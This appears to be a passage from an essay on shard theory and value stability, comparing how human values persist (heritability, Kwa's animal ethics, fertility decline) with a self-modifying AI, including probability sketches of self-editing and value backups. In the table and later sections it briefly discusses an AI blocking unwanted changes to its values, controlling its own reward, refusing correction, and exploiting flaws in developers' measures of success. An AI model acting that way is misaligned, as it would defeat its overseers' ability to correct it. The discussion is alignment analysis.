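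Some critics think the evidence doesn't fully support even this model. Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue that heritability is only a correlation and doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev objects that twin studies count interactions between genes and the shared home as heritability. For example, if a strict home makes children devout only when they have certain genes, identical twins raised there will resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and the usual calculation will attribute this to genes alone.

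Pope replied to Miller that he would have guessed genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, including values. Shard theory is mostly about how genes have this effect. For instance, the genome can't easily connect a fear to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept and stores it in its own way.

Byrnes also thinks values can be both learned and heritable. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child she never hears any, but as an adult she meets more people and hears more arguments, and the authoritarian ones appeal to her. This would explain why the heritability of values rises with age.

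Byrnes's explanation of Miller's figures weakens the comparison between people and AI, though the figures don't refute shard theory. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that innate rewards shape people throughout their lives, so adults settle into whatever suits those rewards in their present surroundings. He cites the fact that parents' influence fades once children grow up. If he is right, Herd's point about the kind child applies to adults too, and their values may last because innate rewards keep rebuilding them rather than because the values protect themselves. An AI without such rewards could then lose equally strong values permanently.

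### How Kwa came to care about animals

Kwa accepts that the human reward system produces human values fairly reliably, and in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* he calls this the main hope of shard theory. He thinks the analogy between people and artificial minds fails at the stage where tendencies become values that survive reflection, because that stage seems to involve more than bargaining among motives.

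His example is his own concern about animal suffering, which he attributes to some combination of three causes. Caring about animals has high status in his culture. He also linked animal suffering, through abstract thinking, to human suffering, which he already cared about. Finally, he went vegan for a month to get "moral clarity" and decided that his moral intuitions were better when he didn't associate animals with food.

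The abstract thinking resembles Ngo's value systematization, since a concern for people became part of a broader concern. The month as a vegan was a different kind of reflection, because Kwa changed his habits first and then relied on his changed judgement. If he had spent the month working on a cattle farm, he might have trusted his new intuitions just as much. An AI that tried out new values on a copy of itself would have the same difficulty if each version preferred itself.

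Turner could reply that the desires for status and moral clarity are shards too, so Kwa is still describing a bargain among shards. But if every influence on a person counts as a shard, the theory can explain Kwa's change only after it has happened. To predict it, someone would have needed to know his culture, which comparisons he would think of and which experiment he would try. Kwa may also be wrong about what caused the change. Pope warned on AXRP that when people look inward, they see what their learning has produced, not the learning process.

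### Children and education

In arguing about children and education, commenters on Soares's criticism disagreed about whether a strongly trained value lasts. If the desire for children lasts, strong training might also give an AI a lasting concern for people. One commenter pointed to smaller families among educated people and suggested that this is because people can spend money on themselves, have sex with contraception, or keep pets. The commenter also suggested that technology has separated things that used to come together, and that religions that encouraged large families have lost followers.

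Fertility has been falling for a long time. Life & Letters (2025) gives a world average of six children per woman in the 1800s, around five in the 1950s and 2.3 now. The effect of low fertility also compounds. If women have 1.4 children on average and a stable population needs 2.1, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations the population is less than 2 percent of its original size.

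The commenter who expected the desire for children to last was mainly disputing the view that an AI trained to care about people would almost certainly end up not caring about them at all. The other reader wasn't defending that view and claimed only a substantial chance that people would eventually stop having children, which is compatible with the commenter's main point.

Average fertility can't show how many people still value having children. An average of 1.5, for example, could mean that half of women have one child and half have two, or that half have three and half have none. Having fewer children also doesn't necessarily mean caring less about them. Crooked Timber's *The Arguments for More (or Fewer) People* (2025) attributes the decline in fertility mainly to parents who would rather put a lot of effort into one or two children than spread it over more.

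Education is a poor measure of reflection too. Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* notes that educated people generally have fewer children, but that the number rises slightly among those with doctorates. The rise doesn't fit the idea that more thought steadily weakens the desire for children, but people with doctorates differ from others in many ways besides how much they reflect. To test the effect of reflection, researchers would have to ask people how many children they wanted, have a randomly chosen half examine that desire, and follow both halves for years.

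Contraception is better evidence about how values guide a mind in new situations than about whether they stay stable under self-reflection. For most of history, the desire for sex and the desire to raise children led to much the same life. Contraception let people satisfy the first without the second, and without having to examine either desire. Similarly, two of an AI's heuristics might favour the same actions throughout training and then conflict once the AI has options it never had in training.

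### Four differences that affect stability

People differ from an AI that can change itself in at least four ways that affect how stable their values are.

| People | Effect on their values | An AI that can change itself |
|---|---|---|
| They can't edit their motives directly | More stable, because change takes time and repetition | Less stable if it edits itself hastily, more stable if it blocks unwanted changes |
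| Their innate drives keep operating | More stable where the drives support a value, less where they oppose it | Less stable if nothing rebuilds its values after training |
| Others correct them | More stable while other people's values stay the same | Depends on who corrects it and whether it can refuse |
| Nobody can copy them or restore an earlier version | Less stable, because they can't recover a lost value from a backup | More stable if it restores the right version |

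The effect of direct editing depends on how the mind decides to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind's concern for honesty is weak during one hour in a hundred, and that it makes 50 separate decisions about editing itself at random times. The chance that at least one decision falls in a weak hour is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If each edit has to win approval on two unrelated occasions, the chance that both fall in weak hours for at least one of the 50 edits is

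1 − (1 − 0.01²)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent

People can hardly change themselves in an hour, which gives them an unplanned safeguard of this kind. But Byrnes points out in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that adults generally don't try to stop their values from drifting, and wouldn't know how. An AI might do better. Byrnes describes a hope, which he attributes to some writing on shard theory, that trainers could give an AI good aims and then let it preserve them by controlling its own reward. This would require the AI to have good aims and be very competent before it gets control.

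Innate drives could explain why people's values often return to earlier levels after a shock. Suppose a crisis raises someone's concern for security by 8 points, and her drives remove half of the remaining increase each month. The increase falls to 4, then 2, then 1. Without the drives, it would stay at 8, and later shocks would add to it. In the lockdown studies, people's circumstances also changed again, so drives may not be the whole explanation.

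Developers could imitate these drives by continuing to reward an AI after release, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes problems with both continuing and stopping. If reward keeps shaping the AI's desires, the AI may learn to exploit flaws in how its developers measure success. If reward stops, its desires depend more on the order of its early experiences and on how it extends its concepts to unfamiliar situations.

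Pope noted on AXRP that correction by others affects which motives people endorse, because people tell one another which preferences they should have. Parents have limited influence of this kind. Byrnes suggests in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that inner reward 3,000 times a day, while praise comes a few times a day and sometimes follows behaviour the parents would have punished if they had seen it. An AI's developers, by contrast, can change the reward itself. Miller suspects that human reward circuits resist this kind of manipulation, because other people would exploit any way to rewire what someone wants. An AI without that resistance is easier to both correct and corrupt. Its correctors also may not know what to look for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the less human-like an AI's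 motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.

Copying protects values best against random damage. If an AI keeps three copies of its values, each with an independent 1 percent chance of damage, and goes by the majority, the chance that damage affects at least two copies is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

The calculation doesn't apply to changes that come from learning, because all three copies might read the same argument and accept it. *Weak point in most important century* describes hypothetical digital people in controlled virtual environments that reset whenever anything important changes. Such a reset could also prevent learned changes, but it would undo any change the digital people had good reason to make.
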